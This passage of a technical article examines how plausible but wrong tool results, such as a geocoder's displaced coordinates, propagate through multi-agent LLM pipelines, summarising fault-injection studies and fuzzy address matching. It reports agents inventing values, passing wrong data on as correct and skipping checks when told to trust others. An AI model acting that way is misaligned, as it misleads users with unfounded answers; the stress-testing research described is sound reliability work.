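Many pipelines give the fuser much less than that. Here is what can happen to the location when each agent summarizes its result for the next one:

| Stage | What is left of the location |
|---|---|
| Geocoder's output | Coordinates, "ROOFTOP" label, matched address |
| Geocoding executor's summary | "The address is at 18.3960, −66.1600" |
| Search executor's summary | "Pharmacies near the address: A, D" |
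| Fuser's answer | "A and D are open within 2 km" |

Each summary is reasonable on its own, but the first leaves out whether the geocoder matched a building or the centre of a city. The second also leaves out the coordinates, so a checker can't compare them with a map.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured the effect of this in financial analysis pipelines where each agent received only the previous agent's text, with no sources or confidence scores. False claims survived to the end in 60.7% of cases with no check and in 58.4% with a check at the end. The paper attributes this to earlier rewriting, which had destroyed the information that the final check needed. A system that passes typed fields rather than only text should do better.

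Prompts can help a little. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), a benchmark of error propagation, instructs its agents to preserve supported information and state their uncertainty. For a coarse result, those instructions could be enough to make agents pass on a label such as "city centre". They wouldn't help with the displaced address, because its label is itself misleading.

### How much of the right area is lost

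A displaced centre moves the whole search circle. If the radius is r and the centre moves by a distance d, the two circles share this fraction of their area:

shared fraction = (2/π) × [arccos(x) − x√(1 − x²)], where x = d/(2r)

For the pharmacy search, r is 2 km and d is 1.222 km, so x is 0.3055. The arccosine (in radians) is 1.260 and the second term is 0.291, which gives a shared fraction of 0.617. Each circle covers 12.6 km², so the pipeline misses 38% of the correct area, or 4.8 km², and searches 4.8 km² outside it instead.

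What matters is the size of the error relative to the radius:

| Search radius | Area missed with a 100 m error | Area missed with a 1,222 m error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 13% | 100% |
| 2 km | 3% | 38% |
| 10 km | 0.6% | 8% |

A geocoder that is good enough for "hospitals within 10 km" may be useless for "bus stops within 500 m", because the same location error misses a larger share of a smaller search area. That share equals the expected share of missed pharmacies only if pharmacies are spread evenly. In real towns they cluster along main roads, so the same error can make a search miss none of them or nearly all.

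### When the answer survives

Some of these errors don't make the final answer wrong. If the geocoder had moved the address 1,222 m west instead of north, B would be 1.88 km from the wrong point and D 3.36 km. The fuser would still answer A and B, which is correct.

Two of the limits don't depend on direction. A pharmacy less than 0.78 km from the real address (2 minus 1.222) stays on the list whichever way the point moves, so A, at 0.69 km, is safe. A pharmacy more than 3.22 km away (2 plus 1.222) can never get on the list. For everything in between, the direction decides:

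new distance² = s² + d² − 2sd·cos θ

Here s is the pharmacy's real distance from the address, and θ is the angle between the directions of the error and the pharmacy. The error excludes B if it points more than about 98° away from B's direction, and includes D if it points within about 57° of D's direction. With B to the south and D to the north-east, the answer stays correct for about 49% of all error directions.

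Whether an error changes the final answer also depends on the question. The answer to "Is any pharmacy open within 2 km?" is yes in every case because of A. Half an hour after A closes, the correct answer is still yes because of B, but the pipeline would answer no if the address were moved north.

A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the intermediate results were right. A developer who tests the pipeline with the westward error would see the test pass, and the same wrong coordinate would then produce a wrong answer to the next question that uses a smaller radius.

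*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* provides evidence that agents often reach the correct answer despite a bad tool result. It started from successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. Across 3,175 such runs with three models, 87.5% of those judged still reached the correct answer, mostly without the agent mentioning the problem.

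That is encouraging, but HotpotQA agents can recover in ways that a map pipeline may not allow. They can search again, and the model may have learned the fact in training. An agent that receives a wrong coordinate usually can't supply the right one from training, and nothing in a fixed plan prompts it to geocode the address again.

### Why success rates don't simply multiply

If a pipeline's steps fail independently and any failure ruins the answer, the pipeline's reliability is the product of the steps' success rates. Seven steps that are each right 95% of the time would then give a right answer 0.95⁷ ≈ 70% of the time. People often estimate the reliability of long pipelines this way, and *Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) similarly states that reliability "decays exponentially" as agents' runs get longer. But steps can share errors, so their failures aren't always independent,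 and a pipeline can absorb an error and still get the answer right.

Suppose the geocoder returns the wrong town in 10% of runs and nothing else fails. A developer who compares each intermediate result with the truth will find that the location, the list of pharmacies and the distances are each wrong in 10% of runs. All three errors occur in the same runs, so the pipeline is right in 90% of runs. Multiplying the three accuracies gives 0.9³ = 73%, which is too low because it treats the errors as independent. If the geocoder's errors instead shift the location by 1,222 m, about half of the affected runs still give the right answer, and the pipeline is right in about 95% of runs.

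The opposite mistake, treating the three results as independent, is more dangerous. The fuser would then estimate the chance that all three are wrong as 0.1³, or one in a thousand, when it is actually one in ten.

A better calculation uses each step's success rate *given correct input*. In the example, that gives 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 90%, which is correct if every error reaches the final answer. Sinha and colleagues propose two measures that also suit shared errors better than an average over steps. One is the position of the first error in the run. The other is the lowest confidence of any step, which works only if the confidence is reliable, unlike the precision labels on Padilla's worst results.

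### How often one wrong value spoils a run

The most direct measurement comes from single agents. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) ran each task twice with the same model, once normally and once with one wrong value in the first tool call. For example, when the agent asked for the weather in London, the test software changed the city to Manchester before the tool ran. Other changes moved a date by 180 days or swapped one patient for another. The agent then received the result of the altered call and continued.

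Although this corrupts the request rather than the result, the effect is much like that of a geocoder matching the wrong town. The agent wrote a correct request and got back a well-formed result about the wrong city. The tools were simulations, so Gurram could compute the correct result for every call and check the answers with a program.

Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% in the normal runs to 74.5% in the altered runs. These figures include many runs in which the wrong value never reached a tool, because the model skipped the call or wrote it in an invalid format. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and every call executed cleanly, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Of the 277 tasks in this group that the models solved in the normal run, they failed 186 (67%) in the altered run.

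The wrong value may not have caused all of these failures. Over all pairs, 286 went from right to wrong, but 47 went from wrong to right, so the runs vary by chance. Gurram also selected the 376 clean pairs based on what happened in the altered runs, so the 67% describes that group rather than giving a clean causal estimate.

In 157 of the 286 runs that turned wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct value, and 135 of those answers also contained values that the correct result didn't support. Only 39 runs ended in a refusal. The models are old, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to o3-mini, and the test setup hid the tools' parameter names from them, so the exact rates will differ for current systems.

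Gurram's results also show how easily a test can miss propagation. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was hardly ever a call to corrupt. Its error rate rose only from 94.9% to 95.4%, which made it look extremely robust. A panel of three language models judged the same 1,085 pairs and found an increase of just 2.5 percentage points, but it compared answers with reference texts that described the task without giving the correct values. A simple text match found a decrease, since an answer about the wrong city still shares words with the reference.

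(Earlier versions of Gurram's paper reported a propagation probability of about 0.62. Gurram has withdrawn that number, because the scoring behind it didn't measure propagation.)

### What happens with several agents

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems. MetaGPT writes code through a fixed sequence of roles that share a message pool. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends faulty answers back for correction. In Camel, two agents work together on online shopping tasks. Each system ran with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3.

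Their robustness score is the share of tasks solved without a fault that the system still solves with it:

robustness = tasks solved with the fault / tasks solved without it

None of the 15 faults is exactly a wrong tool result. The closest is the one called hallucination, in which another model rewrites an agent's output to include plausible but false information or to remove uncertainty, for instance by turning "likely" into a definite statement. A summary that drops a precision label also removes uncertainty.

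| Fault | System | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or overconfident content | MetaGPT | 45.3% | 23.3% |
| Plan that can't be carried out | MetaGPT | 55.9% | 43.8% |
| Order to trust another agent's output | MetaGPT | 0% | 0% |
| Order to trust another agent's output | Table-Critic | 6.3% | 70.6% |

Jia and colleagues report that MetaGPT and Table-Critic generally kept more than 90% of their tasks under a "parameter filling error", such as swapped coordinates in a tool call. They attribute this to the systems retrying after failed tool calls produced error messages. But swapped coordinates in Puerto Rico produce no error message, so the 90% figure isn't a safe estimate for a map pipeline. The effect there would probably be more like that of the false content in the first row.

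The last two rows matter because many pipelines build in that trust without an explicit instruction, for instance when an executor receives a coordinate without the address it came from. When Jia and colleagues instructed Table-Critic's judge to accept answers without checking them, DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and checked anyway. GPT-5 followed it and the system collapsed, so a better model does not protect a pipeline if it is instructed not to check.

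MetaGPT's shared message pool did help when the injected fault removed essential details from an agent's output. Later agents could find the details elsewhere in the pool, so MetaGPT still completed over 90% of its tasks. Camel, which has no such pool, completed about 67%. This supports storing the geocoder's full output where the fuser can read it.

Jia and colleagues also conclude that systems with a correction loop neutralize over 40% of the faults that cause linear pipelines to collapse. The systems they compared did different kinds of work, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) tested six systems on four tasks and also found that structure matters. When some agents made deliberate mistakes, performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, where one agent directs two others that talk to each other,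 and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. Agents in a loop or a hierarchy can only correct errors they can recognize, though, and two agents discussing the same wrong coordinate have no second source to check it against.

### Where do the failures begin?

So far the geocoder has been at fault by assumption. Studies of real failures disagree about how often tools are to blame.

*Spatial-Agent* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the wrong answers it examined to results from external tools. Its system uses tested templates to turn a map question into a graph of steps, then runs the steps with live map services. Bao and colleagues sorted 68 of the system's wrong answers by hand. They attributed 45.6% to poor or incomplete data from the services and 33.8% to search results that didn't match what the system was looking for, 79.4% in total. Misunderstood questions and badly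 written final answers accounted for 10.3% each, and graph construction for none.

The 79.4% figure includes incomplete data that an agent can detect, such as a missing opening time, so it isn't a rate of silent errors. It also includes mismatched results, which may be partly caused by an agent's vague query. And it covers only the errors that remain after templates have removed most planning mistakes.

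Pothuri and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They tested six models on 349 tasks based on questions from a forum for map analysts, with a single agent choosing among 128 tools. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 32.7% of the tasks, although only 2.9% of its tool calls returned an error. Among 1,381 failed runs, 28.3% lacked a necessary operation, 18.4% performed operations in the wrong order, 13.4% used the wrong tool, and 7.8% had wrong parameters or formulas. A run could have several labels, so these shares overlap.

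The tools in this benchmark had little chance to cause errors, because they ran locally on fixed data and Pothuri and colleagues had verified that the tools could solve every task. Planning was also harder, since the reference solutions needed 11.7 calls on average. Some errors in values may be hidden in the 14.1% of failed runs that performed all the right operations in a valid order but still produced a wrong output for no visible reason.

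Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, also places most failures at the start of the pipeline. His pipelines had a planner, an executor and a critic, and they answered multiple-choice questions without tools. The planner proposed an answer rather than a plan, and the executor and critic could change it. If the final answer was wrong and the planner and executor had both been wrong, Barrak blamed the planner, even if the executor had made a new mistake.

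In Barrak's results on AGIEval, a set of exam questions, later agents fixed most of the planner's mistakes when the planner was GPT-4o but, on balance, almost none when it was Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o gave 213 wrong first answers in 526 cases, but the published accuracies imply only about 84 wrong final answers. Gemini gave 58 wrong first answers in 789 cases, and about 57 final answers were wrong.

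A likely explanation is that Gemini's mistakes were on questions the other models couldn't answer either. A wrong coordinate is similar, because the fuser can't work out where 12 Calle 5 is by reasoning.

The three studies are compatible because different parts of their systems could fail. Failures came from live map services in the study with a templated plan, from the plans in the study with long plans and reliable tools, and from the first answers in the study without tools. A pipeline that answers short, routine questions with live services most resembles Bao and colleagues' system, so its developers should expect bad data to cause a large share of the failures. For long analyses of files that someone has already checked, it makes sense to look for errors in the plan first.

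*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into three broad categories. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, lists them as system design issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. None of them is specific to a geocoder's mistake, which would appear as misalignment if an agent failed to pass on the matched address, or as a verification failure if nobody compared that address with the one the user typed.

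## How often do agents notice a plausible but wrong tool result?

The pharmacy run failed because no agent questioned the geocoder's coordinates. Researchers have measured how often agents question a bad result, first with a broken calculator and more recently in longer tasks with many tools. They tested one agent at a time, and none of the experiments involved maps, so the rates are only a guide to how a planner, executor and fuser would behave.

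### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a calculator's output. The output was correct in one version, but in the other they had replaced a digit, shifted the magnitude or flipped the sign, so that an answer of 25, for example, became 21, 205 or −25. The prompt contained no hint that the output might be wrong.

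| Model | Best accuracy without a tool | With a correct calculator | With a broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

Every model tested did worse with a broken calculator than with no calculator. GPT-3.5 could solve 85% of the problems without one, but when given the broken calculator, it often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification for it.

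Models were more accurate when told that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked to verify its output. With step-by-step reasoning, this warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 and Gemini already scored 86% and 93% without the warning, and gained only 3 and 2 points.

Sun and colleagues then gave the models an easier task, which was only to accept or reject each output. Half of the outputs were wrong. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of them correctly. The smaller models rejected more outputs when warned, including many correct ones.

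Two findings from this test suggest that models would have trouble noticing wrong coordinates. First, models were better at spotting wrong numbers that looked different from the correct ones as text, regardless of the size of the numerical error. Moving the Bayamón address 1,222 m north changes only two digits, from 18.3850 to 18.3960. Second, models caught errors more easily on problems they could solve themselves, and no model can work out the latitude of 12 Calle 5 by reasoning.

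A second test, closer to a pipeline, used a simulated household robot whose object detector passes its results to an action planner. If the detector labels a tomato as an apple, every later step can fail. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw the robot's camera image and had to accept or reject each tool's output. Their best F1 scores, which penalize both missed errors and false alarms, were between 60 and 69 out of 100. The models often rejected detections whose mistakes didn't affect the task.

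### Loud and quiet failures

All those models are old, and they judged one output at a time. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested agents partway through longer tasks. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated environments such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a car's controls. In each task, a user makes a series of requests, typically five.

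Kraishan placed a layer of software between the agent and its tools that could make one call go wrong in one of four ways:

- The call times out.
- The tool becomes unavailable.
- The tool rejects the call because of an unknown argument, as if someone had renamed a parameter.
- The call succeeds but returns a wrong value of the right type. A number is off by 20% to 60%, a list lacks an item, or a field has different content.

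The fault happened once per run and later calls worked normally, so an agent could get the right value by calling the tool again. Six models ran every task twice under each fault and twice with no fault, and two of them repeated everything with an extra line in the prompt, for a total of 1,920 trials. Kraishan analysed 1,694 of them, leaving out the 226 in which the agent never made a call that the fault could affect.

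A separate language model measured noticing by judging whether the agent had treated the tool result as a problem. Its input included the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but did not include whether there had been a fault. Its judgments agreed with a human coder's in 86% of 92 trials.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
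| Tool unavailable | 273 | 91.2% |
| Unknown argument | 284 | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Correct value | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents noticed the three loud failures at nearly the same rate, in 91.3% of trials overall, although the failures require quite different responses. They noticed the silent error in 58.8% of trials (95% confidence interval 46% to 71%), a rough estimate because there were only 24 tasks. In 39% of the silent-error trials, the agent used or reported the wrong value as if it were correct.

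The last row makes the 58.8% less impressive. Agents reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked, so some of their complaints about wrong values were probably of the same kind. If they would have complained in 26.8% of the corrupted trials anyway, the corruption itself alerted them in about 44% of the others:

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 0.44

Three of the six models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they act. Each was paired with a non-reasoning model from the same family. Over 450 matched pairs of trials with a fault, the reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their partners but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. The gap in noticing was largest for Qwen3 (67.5% for the reasoning model, 84.0% for its partner) and small enough to be chance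 for DeepSeek.

Kraishan suggests that the extra thinking helps a model find another course of action more than it helps the model check a value against what the task implies. The measure could also partly explain the result, because it counted agents that noticed something but didn't write about it as not having noticed. The result doesn't show that thinking is harmful. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) found that made-up answers rose by 8.3 points when they removed step-by-step reasoning from four agents. They attribute the rise to "silent ingestion", the acceptance of faulty data at first contact.

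Kraishan counted a run as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a run without a fault. Agents don't always act the same way, so even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a wrong value matched 60.4% of the time, which is not clearly lower. Only an unavailable tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

The 60.4% recovery rate offers limited reassurance because it ignores what agents tell users. If an agent reads a wrong fuel level and reports it to the user, the run can still count as recovered because the simulated car is unchanged. This omission matters for a map pipeline, which usually changes nothing in the world and only gives the user information.

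### From noticing to a correct answer

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, scored the final answer, and they also recorded what agents did between seeing the error and answering. They took nine workflows from a company's e-commerce platform, for jobs such as recommending products or summarizing a live-stream sale. Each test works like this:

1. Run the workflow normally and record every tool call and result.
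2. Pick a value that later steps depend on.
3. Cut the record at that point and make three versions of it: one with the correct value, one with a plausible wrong value, and one with an obvious failure such as an error message.
4. Give each version to an agent as the history of its task so far, and let it continue for up to 25 steps.

Ten models took all 501 tests, which make up 167 such sets. An agent that suspects a value can call the same tool again (a "refetch"). The tool then works properly, so every test is solvable. An agent "noticed" an error only if it both pointed out an anomaly and acted on it, such as by refetching the value or consulting another tool.

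| Version | Noticed, ten models | Success, ten models | Success, Claude Opus 4.8 | Success, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | – | 72–83% | 76.5% | 71.6% |
| Plausible wrong value | 21–34% | 28–40% | 40.3% | 36.3% |
| Obvious failure | 47–59% | 51–56% | 50.7% | 52.6% |

Silent errors, in which a tool returns a plausible but wrong value, cut success roughly in half. Of the ten models, Claude Opus 4.8 kept the most of its normal success (53%) and GLM-5.2 kept the least (35%). All ten did better when the tool failed openly, even though a wrong value appeared to give them more information.

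The success rates for all three versions are probably too low, because the language model that scored the answers was stricter than human annotators. In a sample of 100 runs, the annotators accepted 89 answers and the model accepted 69. The same model scored all three versions, so comparisons between them should be more reliable than the rates themselves. The automatic labels for whether an agent noticed the wrong tool result matched the human majority in 87 of the 100 runs.

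Most of the loss occurs before an agent has looked for better evidence. Across the 1,575 usable runs with a silent error:

- Agents noticed the error in about 24% of runs, averaged over the ten models.
- They refetched the value in 147 runs, or 9%.
- The refetch returned the correct value in 87 runs, or 5.5%. In the other 60 it returned something that matched neither the correct nor the wrong value.

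Agents often noticed a wrong result but did not call the tool again. In 57.8% of the runs where the agent noticed, the latest result from the suspect tool was still the wrong one. Refetching never returned the wrong value, so the agents in those runs had not refetched it.

When agents noticed the wrong result, they succeeded in 65.5% of runs with a refetch and 38.7% of runs without one. Some of that gap may exist because agents refetched when the problem was easier to recognize.

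Zhang and colleagues describe how agents can lose a value they have already recovered. In one run, Qwen3.6-35B inherited a time window that was 140 seconds off, with no error message to flag it. Its next call did return an error message, because the request lacked an ID. The model called the earlier tool again to get the ID, and the reply happened to include the correct window, so the model fetched the right comments. But when another tool found no marked segments in the recording, the model invented a ten-minute "opening" and chose the wrong final comment.

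Other agents merged two recovered topics when the task was to pick one, or added claims about viewing time that no tool had returned.

In a second case, an unnoticed error affected how an agent interpreted later evidence. GLM-5.2 had to decide whether a user was more interested in finance or in pets. The user had spent a long time on an article about stocks, but the altered history put the article in the category "Cat". The model looked up the user's videos, which were about comedy, daily life and public speaking. It took the lack of finance videos as evidence that the user preferred pets and recommended canned cat food and litter boxes, even though the task had mentioned the user's interest in news about CATL, a battery manufacturer.

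A list of pharmacies around a wrong coordinate could mislead an agent in the same way.

### Which errors agents miss

The rates varied a lot with the kind of error.

| Kind of error | Sets | Noticed | Success | Share of normal success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category too broad or too narrow | 17 | 9.9% | 14.0% | 18% |
| Neighbouring category | 20 | 12.1% | 19.9% | 29% |
| Number moved to a nearby range | 32 | 34.2% | 22.4% | 30% |
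| Similar words with another meaning | 40 | 23.1% | 30.7% | 38% |
| Wrong attribute of the right person or thing | 35 | 26.8% | 47.9% | 56% |
| Similar but wrong person or thing | 23 | 25.8% | 50.7% | 61% |

The first row covers categories that are too broad, the closest error to a coarse geocode that anyone has tested. Like the centre of Bayamón, such a category is wrong only because the task needs something more specific. Agents noticed fewer than one in ten of these errors, and their success rate fell to less than a fifth of its normal level.

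The analogy is loose, though. The row is based on 17 sets and mixes categories that were too broad with ones that were too narrow. Those agents also had nothing like a precision label that could have warned them.

The house in Ponce is closer to the errors in the last row, where the tool returns a real item that resembles the right one. Agents noticed those errors about a quarter of the time, and kept more of their normal success rate than with any other kind of error. That may not hold for geocoders, because in RITE a second call to the tool would have returned the right item.

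Zhang and colleagues judged that in 21 of the 167 sets, the wrong value would have led to the same business decision as the correct one. For example, average viewing times of 64 and 77 seconds both exceed a 60-second threshold. Excluding those 21 sets hardly changed the loss.

Agents noticed errors near the start of a workflow most often, but these errors also lowered success the most. Agents noticed 26.4% of early errors and 17.5% of middle ones, but succeeded in only 30.9% of runs with an early error, compared with 38.4% of runs with a middle one. Early in a run there is less history to check, but more of the remaining steps depend on the bad value. The trend is tentative because 128 of the 167 sets had early errors and only 13 had late ones. It does fit map pipelines, which usually locate the address first.

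### Why do the two studies' rates differ?

Agents noticed 58.8% of silent errors in Kraishan's trials and 21% to 34% in RITE. Much of the gap arises because Kraishan counted any sign that the agent saw a problem, while RITE also required the agent to act. The gap is also large for loud failures, of which agents noticed 91% by Kraishan's definition and 47% to 59% by RITE's.

The errors also differed in kind. Kraishan's software altered values mechanically, which sometimes produced contradictions, such as more fuel than the tank can hold or a list shorter than it had been a moment before. RITE's wrong values had to pass a check for plausibility in context. Relative to loud failures, RITE's silent errors were harder to spot than Kraishan's. Agents noticed them 46% as often as loud ones (24% against 52%, averaged over the models), compared with 64% in Kraishan's trials.

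Finally, Kraishan's agents made the faulty call themselves, so they knew what they had asked for and could compare the reply with it. In RITE, the agent inherited a history that already contained the error.

That last difference is relevant to multi-agent pipelines, although both studies tested single agents. An executor that reads a geocoder's reply is in much the same position as Kraishan's agents. A fuser is more like RITE's agents, because it inherits results from calls that other agents made. It may well do worse than RITE's agents, since many fusers have no tools and couldn't refetch a value they doubted.

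The results also depend on which models were tested. Kraishan used Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two Qwen3 models. RITE included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.2, Hy3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and four Qwen models. Stronger models have come out since, and they may notice more wrong results.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) gives some reason for doubt, however. Its agents had to report how many records in a catalogue met certain conditions. Faults in the catalogue service, such as ignoring one of the conditions, made it return a wrong count. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, which are all newer than the models in RITE, reported a wrong count in 89%, 62% and 59% of the faulty runs.

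### Does it help to tell an agent to check?

Adding a disclaimer to the prompt worked well for Sun and colleagues in 2024, but similar instructions have done little in longer tasks. In an extra 480 trials with the two Claude Haiku 4.5 versions, Kraishan asked the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. The rate at which it noticed silent errors went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

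Dip and colleagues got much the same result with seven open-weight models. Without any safeguard, the models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of faulty runs. The rate was 73.3% with a prompt that urged caution and 72.3% with a checklist based on Sun and colleagues'. These prompts made little difference because the service returned a single number, and a model could not tell from that number alone that it was wrong. The same is true of a geocoder's coordinates.

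Telling agents to be honest has a similar limit. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never invent a value, made-up answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs overall, mostly where the tool had returned an error. The instruction did not help where the tool had returned partial data without an error, because an agent that treats the data as complete has no reason to apply it. Made-up answers in those cases went from 38% to 40%.

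RITE's more demanding State Checker instructs the model to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable and to decide in a separate step whether to verify it before using it. Zhang and colleagues tried it with three models on about half of the sets. All three noticed more errors and refetched more values, and GLM-5.2's refetch rate more than tripled. Success rose only a little, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8. The instruction helped agents start checking, but they still had to keep the corrected value and use it properly.

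The best result for a prompt comes from Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi's *When Tools Lie* (2026). They corrupted one tool result in each of 31 maths problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 72.4% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 81.5%. When the software sent every first answer back with a request to reconsider it, both models solved 100%.

Making the check compulsory was important, because when the models could choose whether to call a separate reviewer, they did so in only 7 of 54 trials and accuracy stayed near 80%. However, the problems were easy enough for the models to redo without a tool, which isn't possible with an address. The fault also occurred only once, so in 11 of the 55 trials with compulsory checking the agent got the right value by repeating the call.

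In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), Zhang, Wan and colleagues had a search tool return misleading pages throughout the run. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 44.8 out of 100 with correct pages, 22.3 with no pages and 4.7 with misleading ones. Telling agents to be sceptical of the tool helped only modestly.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) separates the effect of telling an agent to check its answer from the effect of giving it a second look at the data. Agents answered questions about small tables, such as which store had the highest revenue, and a tool returned one corrupted result. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 89% of tasks with a single attempt. With a second attempt, it succeeded in 90% when told to verify its first answer, 97% when that instruction included a longer checklist, and 100% when it tried again without seeing the first answer or being told to check it.

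The second attempt worked because the tool was returning correct data by then. In a smaller experiment, Tao and Yin controlled whether the second attempt received correct or corrupted data. With correct data, agents gave the right answer in all 48 fresh attempts and in 47 of 48 reviews of the earlier work. When the data were still corrupted, they got none right with either method.

An executor that sends the same address to the same geocoder again is normally in the second situation, even if its prompt includes instructions to check results. To find the error, it has to compare the result with something else, such as the address the user typed, which is already available.

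## Can fuzzy matching reveal that a tool answered about the wrong place?

Many geocoders return the address they matched along with its coordinates. If a user types an address in "Bayamón" and the geocoder matches a house in Ponce, the returned address will usually contain the word "Ponce". An executor can compare the two addresses as text without using a second tool or knowing where either house is.

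A geocoder returns addresses in its own format, so the text often differs from the address requested even when the place is right. Fuzzy matching scores how similar the two strings are, usually from 0 to 1. The software accepts a result that scores above one threshold, rejects one that scores below a lower threshold, and checks anything in between, for instance by asking the user which address they meant. Many systems use a single threshold and skip this check.

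### Three kinds of score

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Santos, Murrieta-Flores and Martins, in *Learning to Combine Multiple String Similarity Metrics for Effective Toponym Matching*, give the example of two names for Lisbon. Turning "Lisboa" into "Lisbonne" takes one substitution and two insertions, so the distance is 3. Dividing by the length of the longer string gives a normalised score:

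edit score = 1 − distance / length of the longer string = 1 − 3/8 = 0.625

Token-based scores split each string into pieces, such as words or short runs of letters, and count the pieces they share. A common version is the Jaccard score:

token score = pieces in both strings / pieces in either string

Word order doesn't affect this score. "Madeira Island" and "Island of Madeira" share two of their three distinct words, so they score 0.67, while edit distance counts the reordering as many separate edits.

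Embedding-based scores use a model that turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine score = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Embeddings can connect names that share few letters. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) gives the example of "OKC" and "Oklahoma City", whose vectors lie close together. A typo such as "Montegomery" is only one letter away from "Montgomery", but its vector may not be close.

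### A high score for the wrong town

Here are two pairs for which the scores mislead:

| Requested | Matched | Same place? | Edit score | Token score (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Main Street, Springfield, IL | 12 Main Street, Springfield, MA | No | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| St Petersburg | Saint Petersburg | Yes | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The two Springfield addresses differ in 2 of 31 characters, although the towns are over 1,400 km apart. The Petersburg names differ by three inserted letters in a string of 16 characters. An edit score threshold of 0.9 therefore accepts the Springfield match, which is wrong, and rejects the Petersburg match, which is right.

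Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the wrong pair has the higher score. Any threshold low enough to accept "Saint Petersburg" also accepts the wrong Springfield. Counting words ranks the pairs in the same wrong order.

Fuzzy matching is less likely to reveal a wrong place when both addresses share extra text, because the part that differs makes up a smaller share of each address. If both Springfield addresses end with ", United States of America", their edit score rises to 0.96.

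Embeddings can fail in the same way. *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution* (2026) uses the example of Nuru Tadesse, an invented person who lives in Rustavi, in the country of Georgia. A general-purpose embedding model gave a score of 0.750 to a record of "Nuru T." at the same address, but a higher score of 0.772 to a record of "Nuru Tadesse" in Salem, Oregon. After fine-tuning, the scores were 0.797 and 0.450, so a threshold could separate the two records.

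### Comparing the parts separately

A better check splits each address into house number, street, town and region, and applies a different rule to each part. State codes must match exactly, so "IL" against "MA" is a mismatch even if the rest of the address agrees. Street and town names can differ by a typo. Software can also expand abbreviations first, turning "St" into "Street" at the end of a street name and into "Saint" in a town name, so that "St Petersburg" and "Saint Petersburg" score 1.

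*Toward building next-generation Geocoding systems* (2025), a review of geocoding research, describes systems that learn these rules from examples. They score each field, and a classifier learns the thresholds from address pairs labelled as matching or not.

Shop names can also combine a core, such as "Fresca's", with a description, such as "Peruvian Restaurant". Santos and colleagues describe a method that Facebook used to find duplicate places, which separates the two. The full names "Farmacia San José" and "Farmacia San Juan" have an edit score of 0.82, partly because they share the word "Farmacia". Without that word, the score falls to 0.63.

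Comparing parts also helps with coarse results. If the user gave a street and the matched address is just "Bayamón, Puerto Rico", the executor can report that the geocoder found only the city, without needing a precision label.

### Adding the expected region

Expanding abbreviations gives St Petersburg in Florida and Saint Petersburg in Russia a perfect match score, even though they are about 8,500 km apart. Comparing the names alone can't separate them, so the check also needs the country, state or municipality the result should be in.

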